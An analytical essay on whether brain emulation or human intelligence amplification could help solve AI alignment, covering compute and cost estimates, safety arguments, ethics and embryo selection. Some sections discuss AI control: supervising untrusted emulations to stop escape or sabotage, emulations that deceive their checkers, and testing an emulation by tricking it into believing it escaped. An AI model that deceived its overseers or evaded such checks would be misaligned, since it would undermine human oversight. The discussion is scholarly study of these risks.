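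Learning happens more slowly. Synapses become stronger or weaker over minutes to hours, and over days to weeks new ones form while others disappear. The rules that govern these changes are the least understood part of the problem. Most brain models leave them out, so their synapses keep the long-term strengths they started with. The 2025 report's estimates of how much computing a human emulation would need also leave them out.

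An emulation with frozen synapses would be useless as a researcher. It might follow a short argument, and according to the memo it could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. But it could not remember the morning's experiment in the afternoon, learn a new technique, or slowly change its mind about a theory. Written notes would not help much, because it could use only as much of them as a person can keep in mind. A language model's weights are also fixed during use, but it can take in many thousands of words of notes at once.

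The obvious way to discover the update rules would be to watch individual synapses change in a working brain, but no current technique has the necessary resolution. Electron and expansion microscopy both require dead tissue, so they capture each synapse only once and can't show how strong it was an hour earlier or what changed it. Scanning a second animal an hour later would not help, because its synapses are different. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on these changes, even for the transparent larval zebrafish.

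Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate each one in a known way, preserve it after a set time and measure what had changed. Repeating this for many cell types, inputs and delays would produce a table from which they could infer the neurons' update rules. According to the memo, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they would in a brain. Simulating the molecules inside a synapse would avoid the lab work, but each measurement would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Researchers might have to do most of this work only once, because people probably differ much more in their wiring than in their update rules.

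Small errors in an emulation could matter. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, tranquillisers such as benzodiazepines interfere with new memories, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects thinking. The memo suggests that a copy with slightly wrong update rules would be like a person on long-term medication, recognisably the same but with altered learning and temperament. It also says that emulation might simply produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane". Many people do excellent research while taking antidepressants, so errors that resemble the effects of a drug are less worrying than an error that no drug produces and that grows over years of simulated life.

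### Forecasts

People have been too optimistic about brain emulation before. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. His Blue Brain Project had begun in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with a budget of about €1 billion. The two projects produced useful tools and data, but no working copy of a rodent or human brain.

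In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many futures under different assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance that brain emulation will arrive before 2064, if it is possible at all.

Schons's optimistic forecast is a mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. It assumes that funding is generous and that emulations of smaller brains succeed first. He says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is about twenty years before his optimistic date for a human emulation.

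Even the optimistic date may not be for the kind of emulation that alignment research needs. Schons expects modellers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would probably be generic, without any particular person's memories, personality, training in AI or record of good judgement. The update rules may not be ready by then either. In his $100 million budget for emulating an insect, Schons declined to guess what it would cost to study how connections grow and disappear.

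Schons doubts that AI would speed up every step equally. Tracing neurons in images is a task for software, but many other steps involve handling tissue, and each depends on the one before. The memo covers a more extreme case, in which AGI arrives tomorrow and does all the thinking. It could design better experiments and trace neurons at almost no cost, but neurons in a dish would still take at least one to three months to mature.

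On that assumption, finding and checking the update rules would take 3 to 12 months. Scanning and testing a mouse brain would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning the human would take 2 to 4 more. Done in sequence, these steps would take 7 to 20 months. The author thinks six months is just possible if everything works the first time and someone spends about $10 billion on equipment, but considers more than a year realistic. The memo's opening summary is more pessimistic and puts emulation several years after AGI.

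The same author thinks spending money now would do little to change this, because the field is too small to expand quickly. In a calculation about a possible moratorium on AI, he estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by about nine days. Spending hundreds of billions, as companies now do on AI, would make a real difference, but he does not expect that to happen.

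### Five times faster than a person

The speed of a faithful emulation would depend on the size of the computer running it and how quickly the computer's parts can communicate.

The reference model in the 2025 report divides each neuron into five compartments and simulates the whole brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Running it at human speed would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second, 98% of them for synapses. This would require about 200,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nothing happens at a given synapse in nearly all of those steps. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would cut the total work by a factor of 10 to 50.

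Memory then becomes the limit. The machine has to store the current state of every synapse, active or not, where its processors can reach it quickly. With the extra information needed for learning, this comes to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation needs about 40,000 chips. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 and its lowest is 10,000, but both assume that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the person, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives one to three petabytes for a human brain, which would fill between 12,500 and 37,500 chips.

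The number of chips determines how much work each one does per step. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. It must also exchange signals with the other chips before the next step can begin. Each step can take up to 100 microseconds at human speed, or 100/*N* microseconds at *N* times human speed.

| Speed-up | Time for each step | Does the work fit? | Thinking time in a four-year lead |
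|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | Yes | 4 years |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | Yes, with 9 microseconds left for communication | 20 years |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | No, computing alone takes 11 | 40 years |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | No, one network round trip takes about this long | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | No | 4,000 years |

On these figures, a four-year lead would yield twenty years of research, rather than the four thousand Salamon once imagined. It would yield fifteen if the developer had to spend the first year building the emulation. Even twenty years is less than one of the 25-year chunks in Soares's model.

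Even a fivefold speed-up is far beyond anything achieved so far. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,012 processors. They guessed most of the wiring from a brain scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, less than a third of the usual estimate. Five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to compute, 120 times as long as in a real brain, mainly because the processors spent so long waiting for data from one another. Running five times as fast as a real brain would require a machine 600 times as fast as theirs, and the model would also have to be more detailed.

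More chips would help up to a point. Ten times as many would reduce the computing time to about one microsecond per step. If communication added only one more microsecond, the emulation would run nearly 50 times faster than a person, and a four-year lead would give it almost 200 years of thinking time. But the 200,000 chips would have to synchronize ten thousand times for every second the emulated person experiences, and no published test has tried this kind of simulation near that scale.

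At the usual rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the 20,000 chips for one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Over a four-year lead, each emulated researcher would cost $1.4 billion. At five times human speed, an hour of the researcher's thought would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Running large numbers of emulations is also infeasible for now. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, and 1% of those could run 50 emulations. The chips for a single emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

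These prices would rule out emulations for ordinary work, but they matter less if alignment depends on a few long chains of thought that only a few people can follow. A government or a large AI company could afford $1.4 billion for an emulation of one of those people. Twenty years of an exceptional person's thinking, done in four years, might well be worth having, though it is a much smaller benefit than the one that made emulation attractive.

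### Could a cheaper copy think faster?

The estimate of five times human speed applies to one design on one kind of chip, the H100, which dates from 2022. Newer chips have up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 7,000 of them could hold the emulation that the central estimate spreads over about 20,000 H100s. Using fewer chips would save money but wouldn't necessarily make the emulation faster, because each chip would have to simulate about three times as many neurons, and so compute about three times as fast to maintain the same speed.

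Schons notes that neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way a brain is organised, might run emulations more efficiently, though he gives no figures. Signals between distant parts of a real brain also take several milliseconds to arrive, so a machine that kept neighbouring neurons on the same chip would not need to send every signal across the network within one step. No known physical law therefore limits the speedup to five times, but reaching a thousand would still take a 200-fold improvement over a machine that does not yet exist.

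Using simpler neuron models would mainly make the emulation faster. If a single voltage per neuron were enough, computing time would drop from 11 microseconds to a small fraction of a microsecond, and communication would be the main limit on speed. The number of chips would hardly change, because synapses take up most of the memory. Very simple neuron models were enough to predict some of a fly's reflexes, but nobody knows what a human emulation would lose by using them.

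A more ambitious idea is distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full emulation does. The savings could be very large. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, and about 15 H100s could supply that for $30 an hour. Emulations that cheap could run in large numbers, and perhaps much faster. But Carlsmith's estimate is for performing the same tasks as a brain, which a program might do without being a copy of any particular person.

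Distillation also needs a working emulation to learn from, so it cannot make the first one arrive sooner. It most easily copies the next few seconds of behaviour. To learn how someone's beliefs develop over a year, the network would need examples of the emulation living through whole years, each costing about $70 million and taking ten weeks at five times human speed. A researcher's value lies mostly in behaviour over long periods, which the memo's author doubts distillation would preserve. The author also could not work out how much distillation would save.

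Engineers could also skip the scan and instead record a living person's brain activity, speech and work for as long as possible, then train a neural network to predict all of it. Nobody would have to die, the result would run as fast as other AI models, and the project could start now. But the recordings contain little information. Functional magnetic resonance imaging covers the whole brain, but each data point typically averages tens of thousands of neurons over a second or more. The largest datasets that Zanichelli and colleagues found contain about 200 hours per person. Many different sets of synapses would fit the same recordings, so training could not determine which set the person has.

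Under the 2008 roadmap's definition, this would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary. Brain recordings might still make it a better imitation than text alone would, perhaps by capturing hesitation or the effort behind an answer, and that would be worth testing. But developers couldn't assume that the network had the original person's motives, and would have to check its motives much as they would any other AI system's.

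## Would brain emulation make AI safer or more dangerous?

People who favour emulation as a route to safe AI usually argue that an emulated person would keep that person's values. Operators could test the emulation, copy it if it did well, and trust it with alignment work that they wouldn't give to an AI system trained from scratch. Each part of this argument has problems. Research towards emulation could also help AI developers build more powerful systems long before anyone emulates a person.

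### Would an emulation keep a person's values?

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulations with AGI that programmers build from scratch. The programmers would have to work out how to specify values such as fairness and happiness, and then how to make the system adopt them. An emulation would start with whatever compassion and other human values the donor had. Psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. Small mistakes in the copy might not matter, because brains tolerate small disturbances. An emulation that turned out badly would at first be about as capable as a person, and no person has taken over the world.

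Part of this comparison is out of date because language models have learned a great deal about human values from text. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expresses doubt that an emulation would add much that researchers couldn't learn more cheaply from language models and living people. But a system can know what people value without caring about it. An emulation's remaining advantage is that it would have the motives of the person copied, provided the copy is accurate enough.

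According to the memo, people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but small chemical changes affect how they learn and feel. An early emulation with slightly wrong update rules would resemble someone whose brain chemistry had been altered by long-term medication. It might pass every interview in its first week and still become a different person over the following year. To catch this, its operators would have to test it for about as long as they wanted it to work.

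Even a perfect copy would be in a situation no human has faced. The original person would be dead, other people could pause or duplicate the copy at will, and it might be working on a problem that decides humanity's future. The memo's author doubts that it would stay trustworthy under those conditions. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a summary of a 2019 workshop, reports that Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies Foundation, raised the possibility that a single malicious person might become too powerful to oppose after being emulated. This worry is serious if emulations are fast, cheap and easy to copy, but much less so if an emulation thinks at five times human speed and occupies 20,000 chips that someone else can switch off.

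Some advocates also want to make emulations more intelligent than their donors. Eth accepts that every modification could change an emulation's values, but expects emulated people to avoid changes that would turn them into someone they didn't want to be. That assumes they could predict the effects. According to the memo, the effects would be very hard to interpret, probably harder than in an artificial system whose design the developers control. If a common drug can alter someone's personality, making that person much more intelligent is likely to alter it more.

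Competition could make this worse. At the same workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, described an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that are not quite human. Removing part of an emulation's humanity might make it better at something else, and an organisation in a race would be tempted to do so. Eth expects the public to insist on ethical donors while the technology is new, but he concedes that once emulations become ordinary workers, employers would select them mainly for profit.

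### Is a copied person easier to trust than an AI system?

According to the memo, an AI system may be the more trustworthy of the two. Developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a human brain, and they will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing it.

The point about visibility is weaker than it looks, because an emulation is also software. Its operators could read every value in it, save it and run the same moment again. They would lack practice, since nobody has ever had an emulated human to inspect. They would have the advantage of a real person to compare it with, but the scan would have killed that person, so they would have to rely on recordings, written work and the memories of people who knew the original.

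An emulation with excellent values might still build an unsafe AI by accident. Eth discusses Bostrom's argument that developing emulations first would add a dangerous transition before the arrival of AI built from the ground up. That AI will probably become more powerful than any emulation, because the design of the human brain doesn't constrain it, so humanity has to get through its arrival whether or not emulations come first.

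Eth replies that emulated researchers would make the later transition safer, because they would be capable, ethical people who think much faster than anyone alive. If they couldn't build safe AI, ordinary people would be even less likely to. He uses the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think roughly 1,000 times faster than people. At five times human speed, they would improve the odds of safe AI much less, and Bostrom's objection would be harder to answer.

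*Digital people could make AI safer*, an online essay, gives another reason for developing emulations first. If emulated people were cheap to consult, AI developers could ask for human judgement at many more points in training. But on present estimates, an hour of an emulated person's thought would cost about forty times as much as an hour of a senior professional's.

### What AI developers could take from a half-finished emulation

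Eth describes the relation between an AI's safety and its likeness to the brain as a J-shaped curve. AI that borrows a few features of the brain is less safe than AI built from the ground up, because it is messier and harder to align. As AI becomes very similar to the brain, it takes on human values and safety rises steeply. Research towards emulation starts far from emulating a complete person, so it has to pass through the dangerous part of the curve.

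*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, another online essay, bases its main argument on this problem. Its author thinks a complete, faithful emulation would be very helpful, but objects to the partial emulations researchers would produce on the way. The essay counts even one neuron modelled accurately over a long period as a partial emulation, and its argument also covers the tools and knowledge needed to make such models.

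An emulation needs many components, including a scan, models of each type of neuron and update rules. The author argues that researchers will improve these separately over many years, and that some will prove much harder than others. Researchers will be able to reproduce some of the mechanisms that make people intelligent well before anyone can emulate a whole person. AI developers are good at finding uses for such mechanisms and won't need to wait for the ones that make people kind. The author therefore estimates that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and expects most projects that make real progress to stop in that range.

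This might happen with a mouse emulation, for example. The emulated mouse would be harmless, and researchers would want to test one before emulating a person. But another group could copy the model of its cortex, make it many times larger and train it as an AI system, without caring whether the result resembled a mouse or a human.

Using machine learning to build emulations adds to the danger. Where biologists can't measure how a mechanism works, engineers can train a neural network to do the same job, much as Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model of the fly's visual system to detect motion. The trained network may do that job differently from the brain. In one hypothetical case, an emulation matches a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, as learning rules that no human has take effect. It would be less human than its makers intended and perhaps more capable, and building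 it would show AI developers how to combine parts of the brain with their own methods.

A project could try to avoid this by leaving out the update rules, but the resulting emulation couldn't learn, and the author thinks it would be about as useful as a present-day language model. The project could also keep all its work secret until the end. The author considers that implausible, and the number of microscopes and workers needed for a human scan supports this view.

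At least two well-funded groups already want what such a project would find. The author reports that the company Flourish has $500 million and that one of its neuroscientists hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Astera Neuro has a similar plan and similar funding. But the author's impression is that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, because no one can yet emulate much of the brain. The author is not a neuroscientist and says these opinions are recent.

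One reader objected that AI companies are making their systems more capable without brain research, so a leak would hardly matter. The author replied that emulation is worth having only if an emulated person can do something important that AI can't. A successful project would therefore at some point have put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could take it.

This argument is strong against anyone who wants an emulation that will improve itself until it outthinks every AI system. It is weaker if the emulation is valuable for its motives. An emulated researcher might still be worth having because people trusted it more, even if it were no more capable than existing AI systems. Its components would then give AI developers little they didn't already have.

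How much an emulation project would speed up AI also depends on its size. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring forward advanced AI by only about a day, partly because neuroscience has contributed so little to recent AI. That is hardly a reason to ban a project of that size. But the essay's argument is mainly about a project large enough to succeed, which would cost hundreds of times as much and require new discoveries about learning.

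### Could researchers map or copy a brain without learning how it works?

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that research on the brain's basic drives would help alignment more than capabilities. In his theory, the cortex and several other regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other jobs, including producing drives such as hunger and the social instincts behind compassion. He wants researchers to understand these drives first, because otherwise people might build AI that learns as a brain does without knowing how to make it feel compassion.

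A connectome would help much more with understanding the brain's drives than its learning. In the cortex, it would mostly record what one brain had already learned. This corresponds to an AI system's trained parameters, which reveal little about the training method. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits with particular jobs, and a wiring diagram would help show what each one does. Neuroscientists have neglected most of these circuits, except those involved in well-studied conditions such as obesity. According to a defence of this position in the discussion below the essay on net harm, there are a few thousand relevant neuron groups and scientists carefully characterise about ten a year, so at the current rate the work would take centuries.

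Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also want connectomes that reach these deep regions. Laboratories have mapped cubic millimetres of cortex, but these samples leave out the structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Marblestone and Payne think a map of those structures could help AI developers design better reward functions, the formulas that determine what a system learns to pursue. Nobody has yet used a brain circuit in this way, and a map would only suggest which circuits to study.

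The essay's author doubts that the drives would teach researchers much about alignment, and thinks publishing a mouse connectome would make it significantly easier for someone to build a partial emulation. Researchers have had a complete map of the worm's connectome for forty years without producing a faithful emulation, which is some evidence against that fear. The remaining disagreement is largely about strategy. Someone who mainly wants to delay AGI has reason to oppose any research that might bring it closer, while someone who expects AGI anyway may accept a small acceleration in return for better alignment.

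Byrnes makes an exception only for mapping the brain. He agrees that a project trying to emulate a person would probably learn enough to build brain-like AI first, and that somebody would then build it. At best, he hopes that complete human connectomes will already exist by then. Emulation might then arrive at nearly the same time as brain-like AI or, with great secrecy and luck, a few years before it.

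At the 2019 workshop, however, Koene and Sandberg argued that emulation would not necessarily help AI research much, because engineers might reproduce what each neuron does and run the result without discovering the algorithms that the neurons carry out together. This is plausible because developers of artificial neural networks can read every number inside them and still can't explain most of what the networks do.

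There are two difficulties with this. First, copying every detail would take far too much computing power, so engineers must understand something about how the brain works to know which details they can leave out. The defender of connectomics in the essay's discussion compares copying everything to simulating every transistor in the 1972 video game *Pong*, which no modern computer can do in real time, although a program that follows the game's logic runs easily. Second, AI developers may not need an explanation either. If they had a working copy of a piece of cortex, they could train it and see whether it was useful, as they do with their own networks.

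### Would emulation be safer if it came sooner?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. Computers would be slower then, so the first emulations would be slower and fewer, and would change the world more gradually. If emulation arrived when computers were already fast and plentiful, an enormous population of emulations could appear almost at once.

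Their reasoning fits present estimates well. An emulation that needs 20,000 chips can't multiply quickly, and anyone who stole it would need a large data centre to run it. Each decade of progress in chips would weaken both limits. But emulation can no longer come very soon, since even Schons's optimistic forecast puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, with less confidence, that scanning brains before fully understanding them might be safer. Many scans would then be ready when emulation became possible, so there would be more emulations at the start. That would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate. Byrnes also favours scanning first, because it would shorten the period when brain-like AI exists but emulations don't.

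They found that much of the remaining risk depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but it could upset the balance of power between countries if attackers can easily steal it. For an emulated person, theft would also be kidnapping, because the thief could force any number of copies to work. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that fear of this would lead emulated people to demand strict policing of large computer systems, which would also help contain dangerous AI.

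Eckersley and Sandberg, who were considering the dangers of emulation itself, tentatively favoured open research and free software, provided the computers running emulations can be made secure. The essay on net harm concerns AI that other people would build from parts of emulation, and it points towards secrecy or not doing the research. Open publication might reduce the dangers of emulation itself while increasing the danger from such AI.

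### Could untrustworthy emulations help make trustworthy ones?

In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) expected that the first useful emulations might be far from faithful. He imagined something like a brain-damaged amnesiac, gradually altered by engineers, often in novel ways, to make it more productive. A company or government that waited for a better version could lose an enormous advantage to a less careful rival. The longer the wait, the more likely somebody would widely deploy the flawed version.

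He proposed shortening the wait by making the untrusted emulations work on better ones. Human supervisors would check the emulations' work and prevent them from escaping or sabotaging the project. He argued that this could still speed up research greatly, although checking would slow it down.

Checking emulations' work can greatly reduce the time they save. Suppose emulations think a hundred times faster than people, and a supervisor needs one hour to check work that would take a person ten hours. The emulations would do a hundred hours of human work in one hour, but checking it would take ten, so the project would move about nine times faster than ordinary research instead of a hundred times faster. If they thought only five times faster than people, the same work would take 20 hours to do and 10 to check, and the project would move just over three times faster. More supervisors could help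 where they can divide the checking between them. Checking may take longer if an emulation is trying to deceive them.

Emulations that can't form lasting memories might also be useful in large groups, with each copy doing a small part of a problem and then passing on its notes. In the discussion of the essay on net harm, the author guessed how long each copy would have to behave like a person for such a group to solve very hard problems. Two minutes seemed hopeless and half an hour doubtful, because the copies couldn't understand enough to tell good work from bad. Five to ten hours seemed just plausible, and a month was probably enough. But a copy that works well for a month must already be able to learn, so this approach doesn't avoid the hardest part of emulation.

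### What would people owe an emulation?

The first moral problem is that emulating a particular living researcher would mean asking that person to die in the scan for a copy that might not work. Using someone already dead avoids this but limits the choice of donor, because alignment is a young field and most of the people whose judgement would be worth copying are still alive.

Emulations produced by failed attempts might suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals. By that standard, the mouse emulations that researchers want to test before emulating a human would deserve some of the protection that laboratory mice receive. A human emulation would have a stronger claim to protection, especially if it resembled the brain closely enough to be useful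 as a colleague.

Copying also makes it harder to say what counts as killing. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that emulations could have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad". If someone destroyed an emulation and restored it from a backup, it would lose only its memories since the backup. Deleting one of two copies an hour after they separated might be a similar loss, but after ten years apart they would be two people with different lives.

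In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company aligning Emma, an emulation built from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is largely incoherent for the equivalent of several million years, then resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic for about another million before she can think clearly. The company tricks her into believing she has escaped, to see whether she would harm people. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also uses stress and fear to remove unwanted thoughts. Once she is reliable, the company resets her to the moment after a nap and a pleasant holiday, when she works best, and sells the labour of her copies.

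Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which such treatment could wrong Emma, including by deceiving her, brainwashing her and making her suffer. They think developers should delay creating such systems until they have dealt with these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

On present estimates, nobody could afford to treat an emulation this way on Emma's scale. One stage of her training lasts about ten million subjective years, which would cost $700 trillion at roughly $70 million per subjective year for an emulated person. But deceiving and resetting even one emulation could be wrong. Donors might agree beforehand to particular tests, as people do in medical trials, but the emulation could later want to withdraw and would need a way to do so.

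Several of the practices that wrong Emma, such as repeated testing and resetting, are also among Salamon's reasons for preferring emulations. An emulation would be about as hard to assess as any other new colleague without these methods, but using them would give a person with ordinary human motives good reason to resent the operators, who would then be relying on that person to make AI safe.

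## Could people be made smart enough, soon enough, to solve alignment?

Even a perfect emulation would have only the ability of the person it came from. Advocates of human intelligence amplification think that would not be enough, because alignment needs ideas that no living researcher can reach, even with more colleagues or more time.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe that alignment has a solution, but that people are nowhere near it and would not reliably know if they had found it. Alchemists, for example, sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes because they can try again after an experiment fails. People who wrongly believed they had built a safe superintelligence might not get another try.

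Yudkowsky and Soares hope for researchers a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann, who would notice their own rationalisations and expect an idea to work only when it would. They cite Einstein as evidence that something close to this is possible, because he reached general relativity mostly by thinking, from very little data. But Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, and Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics that didn't work. Great ability clearly helps people find true ideas, but it is less clear that it helps them recognise false ones, which is what this plan needs most.

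### One person in a trillion

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and writes online as tsvibt, gives a figure for the ability required. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he proposes creating many people who are seven standard deviations above the mean. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary, of 15 points, so this would be an IQ of 205. On a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion would reach it, which gives about a 1% chance that even one of the eight billion people alive today does.

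No test can measure an IQ of 205, because there is nobody to calibrate it on. Benson-Tilsen uses IQ as an imperfect stand-in for the ability to solve hard philosophical problems, and his target of 205 means "clearly beyond anyone now living". He doesn't aim higher because bigger changes to how people develop would be riskier. He acknowledges that his comparison of the methods is rough, and labels its summary a "table of made-up numbers".

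### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method parents can already buy. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a clinic can take a few cells from each and read the DNA. Software gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

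Three numbers determine the expected gain. The best of ten embryos will, on average, score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of the ten. Siblings differ less than unrelated people do, because only half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families, and this reduces the relevant spread from 15 IQ points to 15/√2, or 10.6. The last number is the predictor's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the score and IQ. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.12, or about 0.35. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is therefore

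1.54 × 10.6 × 0.35 ≈ 5.7 IQ points.

The real gain is probably smaller. Parents give their children a home as well as genes, so a score based on unrelated people partly reflects advantages that siblings share, which don't help anyone choose between them. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis in a genetics newsletter, finds that recent scores explain 4.9% of the variance in IQ within families. This would reduce the gain to about 3.5 points. Even the best possible score of this kind would explain only 14%, for a gain of about 6 points.

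Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a higher ceiling of 9 points, assuming that common variants explain a third of the variance. The ceilings differ largely because the 14% comes from comparing siblings, whereas Gwern's estimate of a third comes from unrelated people and may include some of the family's influence. The table applies the same formula to larger numbers of embryos.

| Variance in IQ that the score explains | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
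|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 4 points | 6 points | 8 points |
| 12% | 6 points | 9 points | 12 points |
| 14% | 6 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| 33% | 9 points | 15 points | 20 points |

Ten healthy embryos is already an optimistic number for one couple. Seven standard deviations is 105 IQ points, far more than the gain in any row of the table.

Companies can make the gain look larger by changing the comparison. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that Nucleus's model projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ...*, makes clear that this is the difference between one embryo and another. Nobody would knowingly choose the lowest-scoring embryo, so the useful comparison is between the best embryo and an average one. That halves the figure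 to about 7 points, even if the model is right.

Small average gains can still matter in a large population because they have the largest proportional effect at the extremes. If everyone gained five points, there would be about four times as many people with an IQ above 160. But most parents don't use IVF, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't think four times as many people at that level is what alignment needs.

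### Fifty points from repeated selection

Benson-Tilsen puts most of his hope in germline engineering (also called reprogenetics), which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high IQ. One way to obtain such a cell is to edit stem cells with CRISPR, a tool that cuts or changes DNA at chosen places. Another is chromosome selection, which assembles a genome from the highest-scoring chromosomes available.

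A third way is to repeat the selection. *Iterated embryo selection*, an online encyclopedia entry, credits Carl Shulman with first describing the current form of the idea in 2009. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Several generations of selection could happen in the laboratory before anyone was born. Iterated meiotic selection would use cells in a dish instead of embryos, repeatedly putting them through meiosis, the kind of cell division that shuffles a parent's genes. Benson-Tilsen estimates that, if someone can get cells to do this in culture, a few months and very roughly $100,000 would be enough to raise a genome's polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations.

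He calculates that such a genome would add about 50 IQ points. A score that explains at least a ninth of the variance in IQ correlates with IQ at one third or more, so an increase of ten standard deviations in the score should raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations. The embryo example uses the same reasoning, but repeated selection can go far beyond the range found among one couple's embryos.

The calculation depends heavily on the correlation. If the score explains 4.9% of the variance, as The Infinitesimal finds within families, the same selection would add about 33 points. It also assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up far outside the observed range. Even the highest-scoring person alive is probably only six or seven standard deviations above the mean on any one polygenic score, so researchers have no data on genomes at ten. Many of the variants in a score are also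 only markers that people tend to inherit along with the DNA that has the real effect. Repeated shuffling could separate the two, and editing a marker would achieve nothing.

Defenders of the idea often reply that farmers have changed animals enormously by selecting on many small genetic effects. The Infinitesimal answers that breeders control the animals' environment, choose sires from very large populations and work with short generations. These differences are a good reason to doubt that human gains would match the predictions, but not to think the gains would be small. It would be surprising if ten standard deviations of selection had no effect or produced a result of exactly 50.

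An average gain of 50 points is also less than half of the 105-point target. The rest would have to come from able parents, luck and upbringing. If the children of average parents gained 50 points on average and otherwise varied as people do now, about one in 20,000 would reach seven standard deviations above today's average. With an average gain of 33 points, about one in two million would. Both rates are far higher than one in a trillion, but producing a team of ten would still take about 200,000 births with the 50-point gain and 20 million with the 33-point gain. A less demanding target, such as a few thousand people at the level of the best living scientists, would take far fewer births.

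According to Benson-Tilsen, the main obstacle is the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry patterns of these marks that an embryo needs to develop normally. Cells grown in a dish for months lack these patterns, and nobody fully understands what the correct patterns are or how to restore them.

### Changing an adult's brain

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and the people enhanced could be experienced alignment researchers who had agreed to it. An organisation could also choose adults, but not embryos, for their good judgement and record of acting well, as Salamon hoped to do with emulations.

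The genetic version would deliver editing tools into the brain cells of a living person and insert the same variants that germline engineers would use. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate is a gain of at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A researcher who started at four standard deviations above the mean and gained three would reach the target, without hundreds of thousands of births. But nobody knows how to get the tools safely into enough of the brain. Many cells would never receive the edits, and the tools damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes also act during development and are inactive by adulthood.

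An implant that connects a brain to a computer needs software that helps with thinking, and programmers don't know how to write it. Benson-Tilsen therefore prefers connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue and letting the neurons learn to use the link. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. This suggests that communication between regions is important for intelligence, and that extra connections might help.

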